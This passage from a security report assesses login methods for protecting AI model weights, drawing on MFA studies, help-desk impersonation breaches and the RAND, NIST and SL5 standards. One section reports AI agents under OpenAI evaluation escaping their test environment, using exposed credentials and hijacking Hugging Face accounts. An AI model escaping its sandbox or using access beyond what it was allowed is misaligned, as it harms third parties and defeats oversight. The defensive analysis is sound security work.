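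The researchers estimated the total number of takeovers with the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many people take illegal drugs. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed 1,525 takeovers among those with multifactor authentication and 15,195 among those without. The researchers then drew random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the takeovers the reviews had caught. If N confirmed cases represent a fraction π of all cases, the total is roughly N/π.

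Each confirmed takeover was multiplied by about 39 in the group with multifactor authentication and by about 466 in the other. The published rates imply that the groups were of similar size, around 700 to 750 million accounts each, so the confirmed takeovers can also be compared directly, which gives a reduction of about 91%. The headline figure is eight points higher because of the different multipliers. There may be good reasons for that difference, such as less thorough review of unprotected accounts. The method also yields an estimate of 59,414 takeovers of accounts with multifactor authentication.

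In a separate sample of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had multifactor authentication and that an attacker had certainly tried to enter with the password. Attackers got into 1.44% of these, or about 113 accounts. The share breached was 1.66% for text messages, 0.99% for app codes and 0.97% for app notifications.

The paper describes text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, but that figure compares failure rates, and the app's was about 41% lower. Text messages stopped 98.3% of attacks and the app stopped 99.0%. The paper also calls the 98.56% of attacks that failed a reduction in risk, although this sample had no comparison group without multifactor authentication. The paper gives no result for security keys.

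These failure rates are much lower than Google's for targeted attacks. The most likely explanation is that most people who try a leaked password are working through a long list and move on when the site asks for further proof of identity.

### A high percentage and one administrator

Automated password attacks are so numerous that they dominate any statistic given as a share of all attacks. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 put attacks on passwords at more than 97% of all the identity attacks the company saw. The previous year's edition estimated about 39,000 thefts of session tokens a day and a 146% rise in relay phishing. One-time codes do least to stop these two kinds of attack, which are numerous but make up a small share of the total.

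Suppose a company sees a million attempts on its accounts, of which 999,900 are automated and 100 are by people trying to reach its administrators. A method that stops every automated attempt and 76 of the other 100 has stopped 99.9976% of attacks, while one that stops only the automated attempts has stopped 99.99%. A vendor could truthfully advertise "over 99.9%" for either method, but the second would have let in everyone who was trying to get the weights.

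The average risk per account is misleading in the same way. A laboratory with 20 administrators that applied Microsoft's rate of 0.0079% over five months would expect one takeover about every 260 years. That estimate is unsuitable for planning the defense of model weights because the average comes from hundreds of millions of accounts, most of which no skilled attacker singled out. An administrator's risk depends almost entirely on skilled attackers, who are too rare to affect the average.

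The large studies are still good evidence that any second factor is far better than a password alone.

### Missing takeovers and unlike users

Meyer and colleagues did not rely on victims' reports, because a victim who notices an intruder may change her password and tell nobody. Their reviewers worked from account logs, which helps, but they only looked at accounts that had already shown suspicious activity. An intruder who copies a session token and works from a plausible location during office hours might never prompt a review.

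If such quiet takeovers are more common among accounts with multifactor authentication, the studies overstate its benefit. Suppose Microsoft's method detected 90% of takeovers of accounts without it but only 30% of takeovers of accounts with it. The corrected takeover rates would be 1.12% without it and 0.026% with it, and the reduction would fall from 99.2% to 97.6%. Only a very large gap in detection would overturn the general finding. The gap matters more for administrators because skilled takeovers are the most likely to go unnoticed.

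People who use stronger methods also differ from those who don't. Google's system picks the strongest challenge that the owner should be able to answer, so it asks for the last login location only when the owner never registered a phone. These owners may be less careful in other ways and easier to phish. At work, the employer usually decides who must use multifactor authentication, and an employer that requires it probably also updates its laptops and monitors its logs. Some of the benefit Microsoft measured may come from those practices.

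Google avoided this problem when it measured inconvenience. In 300,000 real logins, it showed users one of nine challenges, chosen at random, which they could skip after five seconds. It couldn't choose attackers' challenges at random, because those depended on what the victims had registered.

Only about a fifth of the 400,000 phished accounts that Google followed had any new login activity during the study. The attackers may have been saving the other passwords or wanted them for a different service. Doerfler and colleagues say that their sample contains only the kinds of attacker Google had intelligence about. The attackers an AI developer fears most are probably the least likely to be among them.

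### Impostors at the tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service had an online service called Get Transcript that let taxpayers see their past returns. To get access, a visitor gave details such as a Social Security number, date of birth and address, then answered several questions drawn from records. In May 2015 the agency disclosed that impostors had been passing these checks with personal data they had obtained elsewhere, without breaking into its computers.

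The IRS first estimated that impostors might have reached the records of about 114,000 taxpayers through its Get Transcript service. In August 2015 it added another 220,000. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's independent auditor, then spent nine months reviewing the period back to the service's launch in January 2014. In February 2016 that review added about 390,000 more, bringing the total to roughly 724,000, more than six times the first estimate.

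The agency also counted about 576,000 people whose records the impostors had tried and failed to reach. Together, the two totals imply that the impostors succeeded with a little over half of the people they tried to impersonate. This rate is approximate, because investigators inferred which requests were fraudulent from patterns of use, and some may have been legitimate. It is still far higher than the 1% rate at which a stranger, given ten guesses at each of two questions, would pass as a Google user.

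During the slow recount, investigators could identify the impostors only by finding patterns across many requests, because each impostor who passed left a record that looked like a taxpayer answering correctly. Someone investigating the takeover of one administrator's account would have no such pattern to find if the impostor got through the help desk's questions just once.

### Government audits of questions and letters

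The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed six agencies' use of identity-verification questions in *Data Protection* (2019). It was concerned that impostors could answer them using data stolen in large breaches, notably the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Credit bureaus also supplied many of the agencies' questions.

The IRS and the General Services Administration had stopped using the questions by then. The Department of Veterans Affairs had replaced them for some people. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to reduce or drop them but had no specific plans, and the agency that runs Medicare did not intend to do either. Officials cited the cost of the alternatives and members of the public who had no mobile phone to verify. An employer can solve both problems for a few dozen administrators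 by buying them security keys.

GAO reviewed procedures but did not measure how many impostors passed at each agency, so the tax case still provides the best public figure for how well these checks perform against people who have the data.

No published audit appears to measure how often an impostor completes verification by mailed code, and reliable public figures on delivery and completion are also hard to find. The closest measurement is of codes that users had printed in advance. Google's users passed only 7% (±6 percentage points) of the challenges that asked for a printed code during account recovery, and 48% during ordinary two-factor logins. These rates give some indication of how well people keep printed codes, but they don't measure how often someone else opens their mail.

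A completion rate alone wouldn't show how many impostors were stopped. If an agency sends 1,000 letters and 600 people enter the code, the other 400 include real applicants who lost patience and impostors who couldn't get at the letterbox. To tell them apart, the agency would have to use another channel to contact a random sample of both the people who entered the code and those who didn't, and ask whether they had applied. It would also need to record which addresses had changed shortly before the letter went out.

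## Case reports from technology companies and AI developers

The large studies count break-ins but rarely describe one in full. Incident reports, testimony to legislators and court papers sometimes trace a break-in from the first text message or phone call to the last system the intruder reached. The people giving these accounts usually have something to protect, such as a share price, an insurance claim or a lawsuit, so it matters who is making each statement.

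### The same campaign at Cloudflare and Twilio

In July 2022, attackers texted staff at several technology companies links to copies of their employers' login pages. Twilio, which sends texts and calls on behalf of other businesses, lost customer data. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, required all its staff to log in with security keys and lost no customer data. Among public incidents, these two cases are the closest to a natural experiment on security keys.

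According to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 employees received the messages in under a minute on 20 July. The false site's address was less than 40 minutes old, too new for the company's monitoring to have detected it. Three employees entered their passwords, which the site immediately forwarded to the attackers. The site was also set up to ask for a one-time code, as a relay attack requires, but Cloudflare didn't use codes. The attackers tried the stolen passwords on the real login page but couldn't log in without a security key.

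Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of phishing messages sent to current and former employees. Some recipients entered their login credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools.

| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who gave up a login | Three | "Some", with no number published |
| Second check at login | Security key for every application | Not stated |
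| First sign of trouble | Reports from staff within about a minute | 4 August, some weeks after the first messages |
| What the attackers reached | No systems | Administrative tools, data on 209 customers, 93 accounts with an authenticator app |
| Change afterwards | Tighter blocking of new web addresses and unknown networks | FIDO2 tokens for all employees, more controls on remote access |

Besides using keys, Cloudflare responded quickly. Within three minutes of the first message, it had confirmed that its own devices were blocking the false site, and within 50 minutes it had reset the three passwords. A company that used codes and reacted as fast might have lost less than Twilio did, but it would probably still have lost something, because an attacker can relay a code in seconds.

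The best evidence comes from Cloudflare's logs and doesn't depend on the comparison with Twilio. The logs record login attempts with correct passwords that failed only at the security key. They can't show that a one-time code would have failed to stop the attackers, and Cloudflare only presumes that the attackers would have relayed it. But *Detecting Scatter Swine* (2022), a report on the same campaign by Okta, which sells identity-provider software, found that the fake pages captured codes along with passwords. The keys therefore probably stopped an attack that one-time codes would not have. Cloudflare sells security products and advertises several of them in its report, but it also disclosed that three of its staff fell for the message, which would be unlikely if the report were only advertising.

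Three of 76 is about 4%. If each of a laboratory's 20 administrators independently had that chance of giving up a password, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (73/76)²⁰, or about 55%. Administrators may be warier than the average employee, and the 4% figure comes from one message on one day. Even so, if a company depends on every administrator recognising a false page, one of them will probably fail to do so eventually.

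Okta delivered some of its customers' login codes through Twilio, the messaging supplier that the attackers had broken into. Twilio's logs showed that an intruder had searched its records for 38 phone numbers, nearly all linked to a single organisation. Okta concluded that the intruder already had passwords from earlier phishing, used them to trigger texted codes, and looked up the codes at Twilio during the five minutes they were valid. The method worked in a test on one unrelated account. Nobody had to lose control of a phone number or type a code into a fake page. An administrator who receives codes by text therefore relies on the security of staff logins at a messaging supplier she may never have heard of.

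The authenticator app in the table is Authy, which Twilio owns. Authy lets people use the same account on several devices. The attackers registered extra devices on 93 people's accounts, presumably to generate their codes.

Twilio's count of affected customers rose from about 125 on 10 August to 163 two weeks later and 209 in October. The company also concluded that the same attackers had probably been in its systems on 29 June, after persuading an employee over the phone to give up a login. Twilio removed them within 12 hours, but they got in again a few weeks later using text messages.

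### A contractor's phone at Uber

On 15 September 2022 Uber announced that it was dealing with an intruder. Uber's *Security update* (2022) explains that malware on a contractor's personal device had exposed a work password, which the attacker probably bought. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request. This blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request.

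The attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and gained higher permissions in tools including email and internal messaging. Uber doesn't explain how the attacker got from one account to the others, which is the step an AI developer would most want to understand.

Uber found that the attacker had downloaded internal messages and some information about invoices. It was still investigating when it published these findings, but had seen no sign that the attacker accessed customer data in cloud storage or the systems that run its apps.

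A limit on approval requests, a number to type in, or a security key would each have made the attack on Uber harder. This is an inference from how the methods work. Uber said only that it was strengthening its multi-factor authentication policies.

Uber's response also disrupted its own work. The company shut down internal tools, replaced the keys to many internal services and froze changes to its code. An AI developer that found an intruder in a cluster operator's account might similarly have to halt jobs and replace credentials across the cluster, which could interrupt a training run even if the intruder never touched it.

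### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

In 2024, thieves stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. Mandiant, a security company that investigated with Snowflake, traced the cases it handled to customer passwords that malware had stolen, sometimes years earlier. The affected accounts had no multi-factor authentication, so the thieves could log in with a password alone, without deceiving anyone. Mandiant found no evidence that they had come in through Snowflake's own systems. Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165 organisations that their data might be exposed.

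Almost any second factor would have stopped someone who had only an old password, as the Microsoft figures suggest. Responsibility for requiring one was a less obvious problem. Snowflake held the data, but its customers set the login rules, and a customer with strict rules for its own network could still leave an account at a supplier protected only by a password. A laboratory that stores checkpoints with a cloud provider needs to check that its rules for administrators also apply there, including to accounts that nobody has used for a year.

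### Callers at the help desk

On 1 September 2023, Okta warned that callers had been posing as its customers' employees when contacting those companies' help desks. The targets in Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) were super administrators, who hold the most powerful accounts in a customer's identity provider. The callers seemed to already have the password, or some control over the system that checked it, and asked the help desk to reset every other authentication factor on the account. Several US companies had reported the same pattern within weeks.

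The intruders used a super administrator's account to give other accounts higher privileges and reset the authenticators of existing administrators. In some cases they removed the requirement for a second factor. They also connected their own identity provider to the victim's, which let them log in to the victim's applications as other employees.

Okta's account of attacks on its customers is probably the closest public description of what an AI developer should fear from a hijacked administrator account. An intruder who uses such an account to add an identity provider they control can log in as the cluster operator without her security key. Okta advised customers to use phishing-resistant methods for enrolment and recovery as well as for login, and to prevent ordinary help-desk roles from managing top administrators' accounts. One of the methods it recommends is its own product, though a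 FIDO2 key from another company would serve the same purpose.

**MGM, September 2023.** The casino company MGM Resorts is the best-known victim of that period, but how the attackers got in is less certain than most retellings suggest. MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) confirms that an intruder obtained customers' personal information on 11 September. CyberScoop reports that the company told regulators it had lost $100 million in revenue and spent $10 million on the response. VX-Underground, a group that collects malicious software for research, reported that the attackers found an employee on a professional networking site and won over the help desk in ten minutes. Good Morning America repeated this account but noted that the authorities had not confirmed it.

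An Okta spokesperson, asked about the company's customer MGM, denied any breach of Okta's own systems and described attacks in which a caller persuades a help desk to reset a privileged employee's authentication factors, according to Engadget's *MGM says its hotels and casinos are back up and running*. That makes a help-desk call likely at MGM but doesn't establish it, and nothing MGM published confirms or rules out the call's reported ten-minute length.

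**Clorox, August 2023.** CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* reports that Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor Cognizant in a California court in July 2025 for allegedly giving callers network credentials without authenticating them. Everything Clorox says about the calls is an allegation. According to The Record, the calls took place on 11 August 2023, and Cognizant had run the help desk for more than a decade.

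Clorox's complaint against Cognizant includes partial transcripts of three support calls. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the transcripts show support staff resetting passwords without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name. In one, the caller says they have no password and the agent offers to provide it. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of services and that it had performed them reasonably.

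The lawsuit is largely about whether the staff followed the procedure, but the procedure itself is of more interest to defenders. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), the agent should first have sent the caller to a self-service tool. If that was unavailable, the agent was to ask for the caller's user name and manager's name, reset the password, and then send confirmation emails. A colleague would know both answers, and an outsider with a copy of the staff directory could probably find them. If Clorox is right, the staff skipped a check that a prepared impostor would have passed. The emails might have alerted somebody, but only after the reset.

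**Co-op, April 2025.** Rob Elsey, chief digital and information officer of the Co-op, a British retail and services group, told MPs that attackers had impersonated a colleague and correctly answered "a number of security questions" (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The Co-op reset the account, and the attackers began to misuse it about an hour later. Elsey was responsible for the systems, so his testimony is first-hand evidence that knowledge-based checks can fail.

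The Co-op limited the damage because its systems flagged the account within minutes of the first malicious activity on 25 April and restricted it. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and that weekend they cut off remote access. The following Thursday they found software inside the network trying to contact the attackers' website, and blocked it. They rebuilt about 40 important machines and restored service roughly two weeks later. The attackers never managed to deploy ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Payments and online shopping ran on separate parts of the network and kept working.

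Even so, the attackers copied the details of all 6.5 million members, as ITPro's *Co-op chief executive ‘very proud’ of cyber attack response* reports. Model weights take up much more space than names and addresses, so fast detection should help a laboratory more than it helped the Co-op, provided that the laboratory's outgoing connections are slow. In an hour at one gigabit per second, an attacker could copy 450 gigabytes, a fraction of a frontier model. At ten gigabits per second, the attacker could copy 4.5 terabytes, which might be the whole model.

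**Marks & Spencer, April 2025.** Attackers entered the retailer's systems on 17 April, eight days before the Co-op intrusion, and the company noticed them on 19 April. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the same House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they had used sophisticated impersonation, posing as a specific person and using that person's details. A third party was involved in the entry. Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025) interprets this to mean that the attackers impersonated one of the retailer's outside users. Norman didn't mention a help desk, so accounts that name one go beyond his evidence. He had good reason to be brief, because police were still investigating and the company was preparing a large insurance claim.

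Marks & Spencer estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance. The company had two-factor login and had tripled its security staff to 80 over two or three years. Norman said the attack succeeded because 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on the company's systems, and an attacker needed to succeed with only one. He also said that connections between old and new systems made it easier for an attacker to move around once inside. An AI developer has far fewer people and newer systems, so it could probably keep the accounts with access to its weights few enough to monitor individually.

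### What prosecutors allege

US prosecutors attribute many attacks of this kind to a loose group of criminals known as Scattered Spider. In September 2025 they charged a 19-year-old Londoner, Thalha Jubair. The Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that he and his associates took part in about 120 intrusions from May 2022, with 47 American victims and more than $115 million in ransoms. The Record's *DOJ* reports that the complaint describes nearly the same sequence each time. The attackers allegedly called a help desk, had a password reset, took over an administrative account and stole data before encrypting the victim's systems. The department stresses that Jubair is presumed innocent.

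One alleged intrusion, into the network of the United States Courts, began with a call to the courts' help desk on 8 January 2025, according to The Record. The intruders then used five accounts, including a federal judge's, and searched the judge's inbox for subpoenas about themselves. They copied thousands of names, job titles and work locations, which would help anyone who wanted to impersonate court staff later. They also allegedly used a hijacked court account to ask a financial company for an emergency disclosure of customer information.

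The complaint also alleges that one victim paid $25 million and another paid $36.2 million. A group with that much money could afford to research every administrator at a laboratory at length, unlike the cheap hijackers in Google's study. But the tactics in the complaint did not require a state's resources, and the first step took no unusual technical skill.

The Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland* (2026) describes a May 2025 intrusion at a jewellery retailer. The attackers took data and demanded about $8 million. The company's security staff drove them out and it paid nothing, but it still lost at least $2 million in disruption and repairs.

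Attackers can also call employees directly instead of the help desk. In January 2026, Mandiant reported such a campaign against single sign-on, which lets employees use many applications through one identity provider. Callers posed as IT staff and led employees to fake login pages that collected their passwords and codes. The callers then registered their own devices as authenticators, which gave them continuing access to every application behind the identity provider. Mandiant attributed the thefts to deception rather than a flaw in the vendors' products, and recommended FIDO2 keys or passkeys. The Cloudflare case supports this recommendation, since the attackers there used text messages to lead employees to a similar page.

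### AI developers and model hosts

The best-known intrusion at an AI developer took place at OpenAI early in 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had gained access to the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed its technology. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The public account doesn't establish how the intruder got in. A stolen password, a hijacked session or a software flaw would all fit, so the incident isn't evidence for or against any authentication method.

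OpenAI's executives told staff about the incident in April 2023 but chose not to make it public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The news came out more than a year later. A developer that loses technical secrets but no personal data may have no legal duty to tell the public, so published cases are likely to under-represent losses of technical secrets, which are the concern of this report.

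In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in an internal security test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other people. They got in through software flaws and did not have to defeat an administrator's login. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) adds that the agents had found publicly exposed credentials for other services and used them. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access.

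Researchers later found signs of earlier activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, describes evidence that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and were using them from 13 May to probe the site. Two outside experts considered this consistent with the agents' known behaviour. The researchers had no evidence that it led to a breach at the time. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the newly found activity.

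The exposed credentials worked without a human login, so giving their owners security keys would not have helped. The owners would have needed to find and revoke the credentials before the agents found them. Agents also make carelessness with credentials more dangerous, because they can keep searching for exposed credentials and trying them.

Two of the accounts were read-only, which limited the damage the agents could do, but read-only access would be enough to steal model weights.

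None of these incidents is reported to have involved the theft of model weights through a hijacked administrator account, and no such theft appears to be public. But one could have happened without the public hearing of it. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, and Uber's intruder announced the break-in on a company-wide message channel. A state intelligence service that copied weights would keep quiet, and the developer might not notice because it would still have its own copy. If it did notice, it might stay silent, as OpenAI did for a year about a lesser loss. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that such thefts are uncommon, but rather weak evidence that there have been none.

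### From paths to rates

A single well-documented case can show that an attack is possible. The Co-op's evidence shows that an impostor can pass a help desk's security questions, and Okta's warning shows that a help desk can hand over the most powerful account in an identity provider. Together, the cases cover most of the steps between a phone call and the theft of model weights. They don't cover the last steps, in which the intruder has to find the files, obtain the right to decrypt them and move terabytes without anyone noticing. Those steps may be harder at a well-run laboratory than anything a retailer's attackers had to do.

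Case reports are nearly useless for estimating how often attackers succeed, because they leave out failed attempts. When a help desk turns away an attacker who calls, the attempt leaves at most a line in a ticket, and newspapers don't report it. The 120 intrusions that prosecutors describe could therefore have come from 150 attempts, a success rate of 80%, or from 12,000, a rate of 1%.

Case reports can also make one login method look better than another when the two perform equally well. Suppose attackers try 1,000 companies that use codes and 50 that use security keys, and get into 10% of each group. The public would hear of 100 break-ins at companies with codes and five at companies with keys. Few companies required keys for all staff in 2022, so the scarcity of reported break-ins at such companies is weak evidence that keys are safer. Cloudflare's report is more valuable than another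 account of a successful attack because it records an attempt made with correct passwords and identifies the check that stopped it.

The claims about prevention also vary in strength. Cloudflare observed its keys working. For Uber, we can soundly infer from the design of the keys that one would have protected the contractor. At the Co-op, a key's protection would have depended on the reset process, because a help desk willing to replace a forgotten password after a few answers might have replaced a lost key on the same terms.

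An AI laboratory could learn more from failed attacks on its own systems than from breaches at other companies. Its help desk could record every refused request to reset an administrator's login, including which questions the caller answered correctly, so that the laboratory could begin to see how often attackers try and how close they come. Some of the refused callers would be the laboratory's own staff, so the help desk would have to call the real administrator each time to ask whether she had made the request.

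## What expert panels, standards bodies and AI developers require

Nobody has published measurements of how well different login methods protect the accounts of people who control model weights, so advice to AI developers rests mainly on expert judgement. Experts can draw on the experiments and break-ins, and some know of attacks that never became public. But they have to guess how far lessons from webmail users and retailers apply to a training cluster.

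### How RAND set its levels

RAND based its 2024 advice on the literature and on 32 interviews. Fourteen interviewees, nearly half, were senior staff at frontier AI companies that would have to follow the advice, and eight of them worked in security. These staff know which measures are workable in a laboratory, though they also have reasons to resist expensive ones. The other interviewees were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND stresses that not every expert supported every recommendation.

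RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and looked for evidence that somebody had used each one against a real system. The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for the five classes of attacker. A score describes the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops to debate them in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are rough centres of opinion, not averages. RAND disregarded claims that contradicted the evidence, such as that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done.

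RAND's five security levels each correspond to a class of attacker. RAND assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents, then adjusts the result after further discussion. A login method's level therefore depends on which attackers seemed able to defeat the alternatives in 2024. Criminals now sell toolkits for relay attacks. If amateurs can use them, phishing-resistant login would seem to belong at Level 1 under RAND's rule, rather than at Level 2.

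The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 and how feasible it is to hijack credentials. They differed over details of Level 3 and much more deeply over Levels 4 and 5. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Most of RAND's login measures are in the first three levels, so they have broader support than many others on the list. The experts agreed less about which measures improve security most, which makes it harder for a laboratory that can't afford all of them to choose.

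### From texted codes to two approvers

RAND's Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs. Every account with sensitive access needs a second factor, and RAND accepts a texted code or an authenticator app alongside a password. Each employee must have a separate account, and the company must log which accounts open the weights and when.

Level 2 is meant to stop most professional attackers who are looking for easy targets. It requires FIDO authentication or a hardware security key for what RAND calls sensitive interactions. These include direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, and to any code or configuration that affects the system's security. That last category should cover the identity provider's settings, which the intruders in Okta's 2023 warning changed so they could log in as other employees.

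The administrator must use her key for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any that comes more than a short time after her last authentication. RAND gives 60 seconds as an example. Someone who copies her session token can then misuse it for these actions for at most a minute. But an operator who takes a sensitive action every five minutes would be interrupted to touch her key 96 times in an eight-hour day, and may stop looking at what she is approving. Malware on her computer could also act within the minute after a genuine touch. A company might do better to count fewer routine tasks as sensitive than to lengthen the interval.

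At RAND's Level 2, the whole relevant development team may still have access. RAND leaves insiders out of this level's threat model, although it considers them one of the biggest remaining risks.

Level 3 covers insiders and criminal syndicates. Even authorised users can no longer read the weights file directly, and must use an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds:

- Functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's reply.
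- A server where researchers can run any code they like, but which releases very little output.
- A computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND would allow 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated computer, and 20 to make copies of the weights. Everyone's access expires unless it is renewed periodically. At least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass that approval. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect. Several people, including a senior executive, must give approval each time the full weights are copied, for instance to a new data centre.

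### What the caps achieve

RAND doesn't derive the numbers 100, 50 and 20, but some arithmetic shows why a cap might help. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of takeover in a year, independently of the others (an invented figure). With n accounts, an attacker gets at least one with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. If an action needs two approvers, he has to take over at least two accounts, which happens with probability

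1 − 0.995ⁿ − n × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹

| Accounts with access | At least one taken over | At least two taken over |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Cutting the number of accounts from 100 to 20 makes one takeover about four times less likely, and two takeovers about 20 times less likely. Requiring two approvers is therefore much more valuable when few people can approve.

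The weak point is the assumption that accounts are compromised independently, because an attacker who controls the identity provider, or finds a help desk willing to reset the accounts, can take over all 20 together. RAND's caps apply only to people with access to the weights, so a laboratory could stay within the cap of 20 even if 40 help-desk workers were able to reset those 20 logins.

The limit on output has a similar weakness. RAND suggests keeping the server's total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher as an example. For a one-terabyte model, these two limits conflict. The 1% limit allows ten gigabytes a year in total, but 100 researchers using their full quotas could take out 1,200 gigabytes a year, more than the whole model. RAND also mentions restricting the quota to 50 accounts, which would still allow 600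 gigabytes a year.

The quota is a serious obstacle to a thief who has hijacked only one researcher's account. RAND advises assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file, because a thief might need only a compressed version or part of the model. A tenth of the file is 100 gigabytes, which would take more than eight years to steal through one account and two months through 50. The quota therefore offers little protection against a thief who takes over the system that issues accounts, unless the server also limits total output.

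RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, because researchers who can run experiments without being able to copy the weights are less of a risk. The experts also disagreed about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

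A laboratory could record how many people used direct access over several months and how many of their tasks a restricted interface could have handled. If 200 people have access and 15 used it, a cap of 20 would disrupt little work. The record wouldn't show how much security the cap added, but it would let the laboratory estimate the effect on productivity instead of arguing about it in general terms.

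At Level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that guards the weights. The delay protects against account takeover as well as insiders, because an attacker who controls two employees' computers could otherwise propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. Passwords and keys must also have at least 128 bits of randomness. Other additions at Levels 4 and 5 include hardware limits on output, supervised entry, lists of permitted software, integrity tests for employees and a security team of about 100 people. At the most critical points, RAND wants protections built into hardware rather than software assurances. It considered Level 5 unachievable in 2024.

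### What NIST permits

NIST assesses each authentication method separately. It released two public drafts of its guidelines, so many more people could object to them than to RAND's list. NIST also cites known attacks to explain some rulings, such as the ban on simple compare-and-approve prompts.

NIST's guidelines define three assurance levels, which don't correspond to RAND's five. The lowest accepts one factor, the middle level requires two different factors, and the highest requires phishing-resistant login with a key that nobody can export. Most technical rules for a particular authenticator, such as an authenticator app, are the same at every level, and the middle level is stronger because it combines factors. RAND's Level 2 rule on hardware keys is closest to NIST's highest level, so a company's report of "Level 2" is ambiguous unless it names the framework.

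NIST classifies codes sent over the telephone network as restricted. A service may use them, but it must offer all its users other methods, partly because some places have poor telephone coverage. NIST says it may change this status as threats and the telephone system change, so it could further limit the texted codes that a company relies on for its administrators. NIST already bars email as a second channel for login.

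NIST's objection to personal questions extends to passwords. A service must not prompt users to base a password on such a question, or let them store a hint that people can see without logging in. Either would help an attacker who has researched the administrator guess the password.

NIST and RAND contradict each other on passwords. RAND's Level 1 includes complexity rules, such as requiring a number and both uppercase and lowercase letters, and its Level 2 gives changing passwords every several months as an example of strong enforcement. NIST forbids services from requiring either. Services must instead reject passwords on a list of common, expected or compromised ones, and force a change only when there is evidence of compromise. NIST also requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with another factor.

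A laboratory can't follow both NIST's and RAND's advice on passwords. NIST's seems the better choice, since passwords are central to its guidelines and a minor item in RAND's report. The conflict matters less for administrators who use security keys, because an attacker can't get in with only a guessed password. It is still a reason not to adopt a long list of recommendations item by item.

NIST wrote its guidelines for federal agencies' services, and they don't by themselves bind private AI developers. They also cover only login, so a company could follow them fully and still let many people copy the weights.

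### A draft standard for Level 5

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements intended to let AI laboratories reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The goal is for a laboratory to be able to activate the full protections within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, came out of nine months of workshops and research with laboratory engineers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

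SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number of participants at about 50, while the draft refers to 100 people on the technical side alone, possibly because the group grew. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Staff from both companies helped shape the draft, but this doesn't commit the companies to following it.

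The draft contains very little about how people log in. Its only control under "identification and authentication" applies to AI chips. Each chip must use a hardware-protected key to prove its identity and show that it is running authorised software. Chips that work together must authenticate each other before exchanging data.

This version covers requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specially designed chips. A laboratory can buy security keys quickly, so the gap doesn't mean that the task force considers human logins unimportant. Thiergart and colleagues expect most other controls to come from existing US government baselines for high-security systems, and leave the detailed mapping to later versions.

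The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Each organisation decides which commands need two people. It can enforce the rule with approval software or by dividing a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. Dividing the secret is probably safer if an attacker hijacks an administrator's account, because the attacker might be able to change the approval software's settings.

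The draft would keep the weights in isolated parts of the network called weight enclaves, which run only tested and signed code. It bans interactive coding there, so neither an operator nor an impostor who took over her account could open a command line and try things out. The impostor might still try to get harmful code approved.

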